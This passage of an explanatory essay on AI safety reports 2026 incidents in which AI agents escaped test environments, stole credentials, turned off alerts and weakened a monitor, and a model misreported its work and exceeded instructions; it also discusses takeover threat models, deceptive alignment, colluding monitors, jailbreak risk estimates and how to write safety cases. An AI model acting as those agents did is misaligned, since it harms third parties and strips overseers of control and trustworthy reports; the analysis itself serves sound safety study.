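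Meeting the targets would also have helped on 19 July. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But staff at first saw only unusual account activity, and they had to connect it with a particular test before they knew what to stop. OpenAI says it is building tools that would let responders find and halt every run of a given test.

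Staffing is another limit. Diario TI, describing a 29 October post by OpenAI, reports that the most urgent alerts now usually arrive within 15 minutes. But false alarms are so common that only alerts from training the most advanced models can wake someone at night. Other alerts go out during working hours, and alerts for the company's internal coding agents are switched off. If the working-hours rule covers tests like the one in July, an alert at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. As of late October, OpenAI was still building a safeguard that automatically pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

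### The replay

OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. The company later ran its current monitoring system on the recorded behaviour to see what it would have caught. The Tribune reports that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face.

Those hours would have been enough for staff to stop the tests with about a day to spare, even if they had taken as long to respond as they did on 19 July.

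An alert 30 minutes after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July would have come about 76 hours before the breach, though OpenAI says only "more than 30 hours". OpenAI may have counted from a later escape. Its technical report describes one on the night of 9 July, by agents that had first broken out of their own test machine. In that case, the alert would have come too late for another victim, because by 08:30 on 9 July agents were already running their own code in software that a customer was hosting on Modal, a cloud computing company. But that reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the warning would have given staff time to act well before the models could access external services.

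The replay also used an incident that OpenAI had studied closely. Its investigators say they used hindsight to make their monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour in the attack. They did this for a review of past runs, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much of that tuning carried over to the system in the replay. Either way, a known attack is easier to catch than a new one, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result. A stronger test would use attacks that the monitors' developers had never seen.

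METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the older monitoring system, which OpenAI used until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic from internal coding agents that should have been monitored might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood didn't test the expanded system, so their findings neither confirm nor contradict the replay. A monitor also has to keep working when agents interfere with it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports two internal tasks in which OpenAI's agents interfered with their monitor.

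The largest gap is that the replay tested only the alert. In the real incident, people received an alert on 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue. A replay can't show whether the same people, or others under the new rules, would have decided differently.

OpenAI also reports testing a safeguard that depends less on people reacting quickly. In some of its products, a second model reviews risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Reviewing actions in advance can prevent harm, but the reviewer would have missed some, so an agent that keeps trying could still get a dangerous action through.

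### The September detection

On 20 September, the monitors caught a real escape. While trying to identify the author of a blog post, an agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have kept it offline. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is much faster than the 11 days in July or the 54 days in the Medicare case. The incident is also better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the monitors had to find.

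But Mediafax reports that the run continued for roughly two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, says that an automatic stop failed and engineers had to end the run by hand. The response therefore took far longer than the detection. With the doubling failure described earlier, stopping after two and a half hours would allow 6.7 units of harm, about 20 times the third of a unit allowed by stopping after 18 minutes. The Tribune's account gives only the first 18 minutes, which leaves out most of the time in which harm could have occurred.

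When OpenAI looked further, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. Its monitors had rated some of these cases as less serious than it expected. Some alerts had been discounted because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though it had reached an outside service. This was a mistake in judging severity, like the one on 27 June, and a faster alert wouldn't have corrected it.

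It also shows why the 15-minute figure can't represent detection in general. Detection times exist only for failures that someone eventually finds. If monitors catch nine of ten escapes after 15 minutes each and miss the other, the average detection time is still 15 minutes. OpenAI's October post doesn't give the share of misbehaviour its monitors detect, and the company's review of past activity is due to last months, so the number of late discoveries may well grow.

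The volume of records is part of that difficulty. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, helped to investigate the same attack from OpenAI's side. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Both accounts could be right, since AI can speed up a search without being reliable enough to decide alone which alerts are serious.

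### Why the losses were small

None of these failures is known to have killed anyone or caused damage on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe. Detection and response were not the main reason, because in most of the failures the agents had plenty of time to do more harm.

The Medicare portal held no individual medical records or payments, according to the Australian authorities, so the agent could not have leaked any from it even if it had been there for all 54 days. The agent that escaped in September was looking for a blogger's name. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for the answers to a test. They obtained credentials for databases, internal messages and source code, changed a private code repository, and proposed an edit to it that never reached the live product. An intruder trying to plant malicious code in models that other people download would have had the same 58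 hours and much of the same access.

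## Would a catastrophic AI failure give warning and leave a second chance?

After each of those incidents, the developer could study the failure and try again, which would be impossible if an AI system permanently took control from people. Researchers use the term "first critical try" for the first time an AI system is in a position where its failure would be catastrophic and nobody could correct it. They disagree about whether that moment has to come and how much they can learn before it.

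In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the phrase "critical try" is unclear. In one sense, drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned could die before learning from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. And if a failure must never happen, people have to avoid it on every try, not just the first. The lack of a second chance therefore makes a failure worse but isn't evidence of how likely it is.

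People also sometimes get hard things right on the first attempt, as with Carlsmith's example of the moon landing. In such cases, they first work on similar but less dangerous problems until they know enough to be confident about the real one. He thinks the core worry about AI is that developers can't do this, because what they learn from safe systems may not hold for dangerous ones.

### The case against a second chance

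The best-known version of that worry is *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers could work out within a hundred years how to align such a system, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. He would even accept a sufficiently useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he expects researchers to get one attempt and little time to prepare, because within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, he says, five others will be able to do it too.

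Yudkowsky's main argument is that developers can't align a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. They have to train it where misbehaviour is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where misbehaviour would do harm. He doubts that it will, because a more capable system has new options, and some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all or may return after a first fix has suppressed them.

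One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He guesses, for lack of better information, that this will appear about midway through the sequence of problems. If so, around half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be deceptive. Other problems may first appear when it is too late. For example, nobody can observe what a system does with a real opportunity to replace its programmers until it has one.

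Yudkowsky concedes that developers could provoke some of these problems early, in a laboratory. That would be enough only if they could predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

He also expects people to have little time to respond. In his example, a superintelligent system orders proteins by e-mail, persuades someone to mix them, and uses the result to build tiny self-copying machines that kill everyone at once. The argument about training doesn't depend on this scenario, which many readers find far-fetched. A takeover that took five years would be just as final if people couldn't reverse it.

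Wentworth's argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) relies even less on speed. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth says that if this works for AI, we probably survive, so safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. These include sudden jumps in ability and deliberate deception, but he thinks more ordinary ones are at least as important.

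Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's judgements of its output, corrects the faults that people notice and favours faults that they overlook. Similarly, if a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they soon write software that fails silently. Training can have this effect even if the model is too weak to have any plan to deceive.

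Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. Nobody has asked whether the design could be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not show whether it could. Leaded petrol had a similar flaw. It made engines run better, but its effects on people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

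Wentworth's argument is about where researchers should put their effort. It doesn't establish how likely trial and error is to fail, since the worlds where it fails could be the most dangerous and still be rare. But his examples weaken the common assumption that slow AI progress would be enough to keep mistakes correctable.

### The case for correcting course on the way

OpenAI used to think AGI would arrive in a single moment, and it first held back GPT-2 partly as practice for that moment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe from the current one. Releasing models in stages, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, therefore helps safety by revealing problems and giving society time to adapt.

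OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It says it may have to test riskier models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools those models develop. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it also promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

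Iterative deployment applies the monitor-and-respond argument to a series of models. The argument can work as long as each model's failures are recoverable. The series may eventually reach a model whose failures aren't, and the argument then depends on how much people learned about that model from the last one that could be corrected.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. He argues that they can build small models of alignment failures, measure how well they understand what happens inside a system, and study deception in advance. If they fail to solve deception, they won't live to see the later problems, but if they succeed, they can go on to study those too.

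Christiano also expects abilities to grow gradually. Developers already train systems continuously as the systems improve, so they don't have to take a method that worked on a very weak system and apply it directly to a very strong one. A system that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity would do badly in training, which rewards impressive results. He thinks that before AI systems can easily overpower humanity, somewhat weaker ones will have either sped up research, including alignment research, or caused a disaster in some less exotic way.

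AI progress since 2022 has looked more like gradual growth than one sudden leap, with companies releasing many models that each improve somewhat on the last. But gradual growth in ability doesn't guarantee gradual growth in harm. Harm may begin only once ability passes some threshold, just as the water tank in the earlier example filled steadily but spilled nothing until it was full.

Christiano, whom some people cite for reassurance, thinks there is a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", with little opportunity for resistance. He also warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

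*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a forum post, is more optimistic. It points out that engineers don't build the same bridge a hundred times to make it safe, and that physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere before they tested the first atomic bomb. It also argues that the behaviour developers want usually survives as a system becomes more powerful, and that strict limits proved on a weak system can hold for a strong one. For example, a program that plays Go doesn't start playing chess however good it becomes.

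The comparison with bridges works only if researchers come to understand AI as well as engineers understand steel. The Go program can make only the moves the game allows, but an agent with access to the internet isn't confined in this way. In reply, one reader cited space probes that failed despite years of work by brilliant engineers, an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Space probes are a good comparison because engineers can test most of the parts on the ground but can't bring a probe back for repairs.

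### Does there have to be a first critical try?

The optimists and pessimists mostly assume that the moment will come, while Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for it to come. He ties it to an AI system having a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People are safe from a takeover until some system has this advantage, because none could carry one out, but after that their safety depends on what the systems choose to do.

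He distinguishes four kinds of advantage. An "agent" here can include many copies of a model, if they all work towards the same goals.

| Kind of advantage | What could end human control | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to act together | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and prevent secret communication between them |
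| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Very difficult, since cutting off communication doesn't help |
| Long-term correlation | The same happens over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the unilateral kind, and should try. Prevention would be hard if one system could improve or copy itself much faster than others could react, but easier if many people and organisations had strong defences.

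Those defences may create a new risk, because stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work nobody understands might take another AI system. If people need agents B, C and D to restrain agent A, the four together may be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks AI agents will probably gain some collective advantage of this kind if AI development continues unabated, though people could delay it by using tools they can verify or AI systems that aren't agents. Developers commonly use one copy of a model to monitor another, but if both copies work towards the same hidden goal, Carlsmith would count them as a single agent, so the developer has no independent check.

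AI revolts could be correlated in two ways without any conspiracy among the agents. A war or natural disaster could improve many agents' odds of success at once, and one agent's visible attempt could encourage others. This makes it risky to count on a small revolt as a warning, because it might set off a larger one. The time between attempts matters a great deal. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, but they may not if the escapes are three days apart.

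A decisive advantage may emerge gradually over a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than at one sharp moment. Whether people get a warning depends on how long a misaligned system would wait. If systems tried as soon as they had a 10% chance of success, nine attempts in ten would fail, and people would probably learn of the danger from a failed one. If systems waited until they had a 95% chance, only one attempt in 20 would fail. A system that expected its developer to replace it within weeks might have a reason to try early, but relying on that would be unwise.

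Even if people are unsure whether a system is safe, the outcome may not depend on how skilfully they handle it. Ordinary training might not produce systems that only pretend to be aligned. If so, a developer who released a system without having solved the problem would survive. Carlsmith adds that taking this chance would still be extremely frightening, since the developer wouldn't know beforehand whether training produces such systems.

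### Putting up bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Anthropic researcher Bowman, gives the most detailed plan for correcting misaligned systems in time. Bowman says the opinions are his own. A child bowling for the first time will almost certainly roll the ball into the gutter, but bumpers along the lane will guide even a bad throw to some of the pins. Bowman wants developers to build similar protections for AI systems that are about as good as human experts in important fields. He worries most about systems that will do AI research, because a misaligned one could sabotage the safety work people want to give it.

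The plan works in a loop. The developer trains a model and audits it by many methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a sign of misalignment, staff look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. When a model passes, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign after release restarts the loop.

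Most of the correction therefore happens before release, when the developer should be able to undo a failure by retraining the model. This is better than waiting for harm, but it depends on the tests being harmless, and the one that led to the Hugging Face attack was not. Going back to an earlier version of the model doesn't undo damage to another company's servers.

The whole plan depends on the premise that if a system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could detect the misalignment before the harm occurs. Bowman supports this premise with an experiment in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests of behaviour didn't. He also says that Anthropic has seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught.

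That record, like OpenAI's detection times, leaves out any failure that every method missed. The experiment is better evidence, but Bowman calls its conditions relatively favourable.

His other argument is that, to escape notice, a model would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal workings that people can read, even while testers manipulated its inputs. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from artificial ones, without being much cleverer than the people checking its work. Bowman thinks no single detection method is reliable enough, but half a dozen good ones together should be.

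As with the nuclear site's sensors, a shared weakness would limit what the tests can achieve together. If 2% of dangerous models can recognise when they are being tested and behave well in every test, adding more such tests can't bring the miss rate below 2%. Bowman asks researchers to look for shared weaknesses by training misaligned models to get past all the barriers. If such a model gets through, the barriers need work. If none does, he counts that as only indirect evidence, since testers can try only a few of the possible kinds of misalignment.

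### What repeated correction does to the tests

Bowman's first stated limit is that repeated testing and retraining makes the tests less reliable. Each time a developer retrains a model because it failed a test, the developer also favours models whose failures the test would miss. After many rounds, a model may pass because it is safe, or because the process has selected for a failure that nobody can detect.

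Suppose a developer keeps training new models until one passes the tests, and the tests never reject a safe model. The table gives the chance that the passing model is dangerous.

| Share of training attempts that produce a dangerous model | Tests miss 1% of dangerous models | Tests miss 10% of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% |

In the bottom row, a model that passes even excellent tests is as likely to be dangerous as safe, because safe models are so rare that the few dangerous ones the tests miss equal them in number. The number of attempts helps show which row a developer is in. With the better tests, a developer in the middle row would need about two attempts on average, and a developer in the bottom row would need about 50. A developer that has failed 40 times should therefore trust the model that finally passes much less than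 one that passed on the first attempt. Bowman's plan does include stopping to reconsider if attempts keep failing in consistent ways.

The table assumes that the tests stay equally good. The selection that worries Bowman would move the developer from the middle column towards the right-hand one. He thinks a developer with excellent and varied tests could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three tests and bad luck, he thinks a few rounds could lead to failure. He admits that it would be hard to be very confident of this.

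A warning sign may also be ambiguous, because a test can't always distinguish a mistake from a deliberate pattern. Retraining may be slow and expensive, so the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave the developer enough time.

Bowman also sets an upper limit on how capable the systems can be. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways round the barriers that no human tester would have thought of. The loop might then never end, or end with a misaligned model. He hopes that by then, trustworthy systems of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research. The plan therefore doesn't remove the first critical try for strongly superhuman systems, but if it works, people will have better help in preparing for it.

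Bowman acknowledges that his approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. He recommends it because he doubts that researchers will understand alignment well enough in the next few years to do better. If he is right, developers have a good reason to build the barriers, but that isn't evidence that a particular system is safe. Even people interested in this approach can be cautious about it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a model that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that accepts it fully, but says that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

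### Do small failures resemble the large one?

In the 2026 incidents, agents did several things that could be part of a takeover. They escaped from their test environments, stole credentials, exchanged messages and interfered with a monitor. One of the dangerous systems on Yudkowsky's 2022 list gets onto the internet without permission and then builds something smarter than itself on machines it has hacked. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission, but nobody has reported them building a smarter system. Some dangerous behaviour has therefore appeared while people could still survive and study it, as Christiano expected.

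However, the agents were apparently trying to get test answers or a blogger's name, which is very different from attempting a takeover. Making thousands of edits to a disused wiki is also hardly a careful attempt to hide. A system seeking lasting control would have good reasons to avoid such conspicuous behaviour. Developers have learned how to catch agents that cheat openly, but that may be of little use against an agent that waits before acting.

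Lessons from small failures do seem to help with further failures of the same kind. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods after incidents with it, and turned those incidents into tests. It reports that models that did better on the tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's own finding, and it concerns mistakes staff had already seen.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a less encouraging case. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the model's release after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

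After that summer's incidents, OpenAI had good reason to prevent this behaviour, yet the next model had more of it. That fits Yudkowsky's warning that a problem can come back after a fix, and it counts against the forum post's claim that good behaviour usually survives an upgrade. But the tests caught the change before release, which is what Bowman's plan is supposed to achieve. One case can't show how often tests will catch such changes in time, and OpenAI couldn't have decided how to respond to a problem that its tests missed.

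### Will failures stay visible?

Developers currently learn a lot from the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. An agent that intends to cheat may write down its intention there. Bowman expects this reasoning to strengthen several of his barriers, but only as far as it is transparent, and its transparency is limited.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which is direct evidence that a valuable source of warnings can weaken as models improve. Reasoning can become hard to follow for innocent reasons, such as being shorter, so the report isn't evidence that Astra was hiding anything. It also doesn't mean that every kind of monitoring got worse. The alert that caught the escape on 20 September came within 15 minutes.

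Developers can make the problem worse by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model may learn to leave out the mention and still cheat, much as the programmers in Wentworth's example hid their errors. OpenAI's training guidelines, which Mowshowitz summarises, include preventing training on this reasoning and tracking whether models recognise tests and try to game them. Both precautions are sensible, but other factors can still prevent a developer that follows them from seeing a model's reasoning.

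Christiano points out that training rewards impressive results. This makes it hard for a system to hide its capabilities, because hiding them would lower its score. But it does little to reveal the system's aims, because a system that intends to misbehave later can score just as well as one that doesn't.

Wentworth's slower failures would be hard to detect even with perfect access to a model's reasoning. The reasoning behind the fusion generator might include nothing about a bomb, and gradual disempowerment could happen through many decisions that each look reasonable.

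### Does anyone act on the warnings?

A warning gives people a second chance only if they change course. Yudkowsky and Christiano are both pessimistic about this, and Christiano says the Covid pandemic made him less confident that humanity would rise to a challenge of this size. As described earlier, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. But the company's later decisions in 2026 were more cautious than a thorough pessimist would have predicted.

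In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions. About a week later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was a separate decision, since Mowshowitz reports that the pause didn't affect that model.

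These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time and a product because of safety findings. The August pause also shows that the time given up may be short. OpenAI had another escape about three weeks after the large run restarted, although nobody has said that the run caused it.

Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hopes to use the same underlying model for later versions. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Christiano warned about a harder case, in which customers love a model and only the safety team distrusts it.

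Companies may not count some warning signs as incidents. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's guidelines don't treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Failed attempts may be the most useful evidence people ever get for the first critical try, so a company that leaves them out of its records loses much of its chance to learn.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it weakened that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might still respond to clear evidence of danger, but the change shows that a company can withdraw a promise to stop before it has had to keep it. A safety argument therefore shouldn't treat such a promise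 as a dependable response.

A reasonable defence of the new rule is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the most careful company may lose its influence. Mowshowitz attached a similar condition when he urged Anthropic to hold back its next top models until the end of 2026, unless a rival caught up.

But only one developer at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. If every company adopted the rule, at most one would have to pause, and only while it stayed ahead. A developer with a six-month lead that needed a year to fix a dangerous fault could resume work once it lost its lead, long before it had fixed the fault.

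## How should a safety argument deal with harm that cannot be undone?

A company that can't count on stopping an agent in time can still guard against the worst losses in ways that don't depend on stopping it. Suppose the owner of the customer-records agent offers this safety argument: "We monitor all use and will suspend the agent if harm appears." The company would act only after harm appears, when a stranger may already have read someone's medical file. The argument also gives no detection time, response time or harm limit, and it doesn't distinguish a clumsy e-mail from a leaked file. A better argument makes a separate claim about each possible loss that the company can test.

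### Start from what could be lost

The company could never list every reason why the agent might pay the wrong person. The cause could be a software fault, a forged invoice or an instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail. But in each case the money would leave the same bank account, and the company knows which account the agent can use. The first step is therefore to list what the system can affect and ask what people would lose in the worst case. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, similarly begins with the losses that analysts want to prevent.

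The list of possible losses is fairly short for this agent. People could lose money, customer records, the privacy of medical files, and patience with bad e-mails. The company could also lose its means of responding, such as logs, backups and the switch that cuts off the agent's access. Losing these is easy to overlook because it hurts nobody at first.

The list has to include what the agent can do through other people. An agent without permission to delete backups can still e-mail a technician who has it and ask them to delete the backups.

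The company then sets a harm limit for each loss. If people can restore everything, and the harm in the meantime is tolerable, the argument can rely on restoration. Otherwise the company has to work out how soon a failure would reach the limit if the agent acted as fast as its permissions allow. An agent that normally sends 20 e-mails an hour might send 5,000 if the mail server has no lower limit. Monitoring is enough only if staff have shown in drills that they can detect and stop such a failure before it reaches the harm limit. If they haven't, the company has to prevent the failure.

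In a useful drill, someone plants a failure without telling the staff on duty and measures how long it takes until the agent has stopped. By the rule for failure-free records given earlier, 60 successful drills in a row would show with 95% confidence only that staff miss fewer than about one in 20 failures like the planted ones.

Suppose the company can tolerate 500 bad e-mails and caps the agent at 20 an hour. If the bad e-mails start at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday, the agent can send 1,260. With a cap of five an hour outside office hours, it can send 315. Even if staff then take two hours to stop it, the total is 355, so the lower cap makes the existing monitoring sufficient.

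### Making permanent losses temporary

Delays can do the same for payments. Suppose staff check the agent's payments at nine every working morning and need two hours to cancel one. A payment made just after Friday's check won't be reviewed until Monday, 72 hours later, so the bank has to hold it for at least 74 hours. A 24-hour hold would let most weekend payments through before anyone checks them. A delay of any length is useless if nobody checks the payments during it.

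Staff may still miss a payment, so the company can also cap the agent's spending. With a cap of $5,000 a day, the agent can lose at most $20,000 over any four days. The bank should enforce both the hold and the cap, because the agent could ignore an instruction not to overspend. Both measures will make customers with genuine refunds wait longer for their money.

To protect the records, the company can replace deletion with a command that hides a record for 90 days, and keep its backups in an account that the agent can't reach. Small changes are harder to catch. If the agent alters one record a day, 30 of the 20,000 will be wrong after a month, and a random check of 200 records would have only a 26% chance of including a wrong one. It would be better to check the changes than the records. If staff and customers make 3,000 legitimate changes a month, and the company logs every change, a random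 check of 200 of that month's changes has about an 87% chance of including a bad one. The reviewer must also be able to recognise the bad change, for example by comparing it with the customer's request.

Even a disclosure can sometimes be made recoverable. Instead of attaching a medical file to an e-mail, the agent could send a link that works only after the recipient logs in. If it sends the link to the wrong person, staff can withdraw the link before anyone opens the file, but they cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read the file.

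### Preventing the rest

A company can argue that the system is unable to cause a loss, lacks the permission to do so, or needs someone's approval first.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates arguments that a model isn't capable of enabling serious misuse from arguments that safeguards prevent it. Arguments from inability are simple while they hold, but tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay MIRI published as their own views. A model that fails a test might pass it with better tools or further training, and each new version needs testing again.

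An argument from permission depends less on the model. An agent without access to medical files can't leak them, however clever it is, unless it gets around the restriction. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions before they attacked Hugging Face, so the evidence has to include tests in which systems at least as capable as the one the company plans to use try hard to break out.

Approval prevents only the harm that reviewers catch. Suppose the agent drafts 100,000 messages a year with medical files, one in 1,000 has the wrong address, and reviewers catch 95% of these. About five files will still go to strangers each year. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than ten leaks in a year is about 1.4%. The company might accept that if its harm limit is ten, but it can't use approval alone to support a limit of zero. An agent that was trying to leak files would also choose the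 messages that reviewers were most likely to approve, so their catch rate for ordinary mistakes would be weak evidence of how well they would catch deliberate leaks.

The original sentence then becomes five claims.

| Possible loss | Harm limit | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad e-mails | 500 in one failure | Staff will stop the agent before it reaches the limit | Tests of the hourly caps; unannounced drills, including weekends |
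| Wrong payments | $20,000 in one failure | Staff can cancel payments during the hold, and the cap limits any they miss | Attempts to exceed the cap; timed cancellations |
| Deleted or altered records | One day without correct records | Staff will find the damage in time and restore everything | A full restoration of 20,000 records; results of checks on planted changes |
| Leaked medical files | Ten a year | No file leaves without approval, and reviewers catch nearly all errors | Attempts to send files by other routes; reviewers' results on planted errors at their normal workload |
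| Lost logs, backups or off switch | None | The agent has no permission to change them, directly or through staff | Attempts by testers and by the agent itself; staff drills with forged requests |

Writing the claims out also shows which ones are weak. The third claim allows one day without correct records, but a monthly check of changes could leave a wrong digit in place for weeks. If that digit is in a dose of medicine, the company has to check such changes before they take effect. The fourth claim is weak if the rule covers only attachments, because the agent could still paste a diagnosis into the body of an e-mail. The last claim is the most important because the other four depend on it.

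### A trigger that comes before the harm

For some disasters, a developer can find a trigger that comes months before anyone is hurt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a trigger for an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper's hypothetical developer keeps measuring how hard the safeguards are to get past.

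Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice might make. A red team, people the developer pays to evade the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer records how long each tester spends and how many requests the assistant fulfils. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to a ban.

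The developer converts those times into a yearly risk:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards make the same attack steps take longer, so more people give up. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

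Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and none could succeed without the assistant. With the assistant but no safeguards, they need 60 days to reach a 2% chance of success, and half of them would persist that long. That gives 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If safeguards raise that to 180 days, and only one in ten would persist that long, the rate falls to one every 25 years.

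Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any request as if it had no safeguards. The risk rises gradually, because a novice who starts that day still needs 60 days, and one who was halfway through needs another 30. During that time the developer can respond to the jailbreak without waiting for an attack.

Clymer and colleagues have the developer continue the tests after release, while testers search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the developer forecasts that the risk will exceed its limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough.

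That leaves about two months for someone to discover the jailbreak, because in the safety case, the one-month response starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. If criminals kept the jailbreak secret for ten weeks, the response would finish too late. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't increase the number of attempts, although a widely reported one might tempt more people to try.

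Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and its inputs include experts' guesses about how many people would attempt a rare crime. They also leave open how to handle harms that need only a few requests or a few days. The method therefore suits disasters that take an attacker a long time to prepare. For faster ones, the developer has to rely on preventing the dangerous answer.

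The company with the customer-records agent could use the same idea. If its reviewers start missing 15% of planted errors instead of 5%, it should expect 15 leaked files a year, above its limit of ten. It can suspend file sending that day, before a real file leaks.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would become a full safety case, the "north star" mentioned earlier. A Chinese-language report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed process. The safety documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the team that wrote it looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent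 report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

The dissent report is a sensible way to address hazards that nobody has listed, because it gives someone the job of looking for them. It would be more convincing if the dissenter didn't work for the same company.

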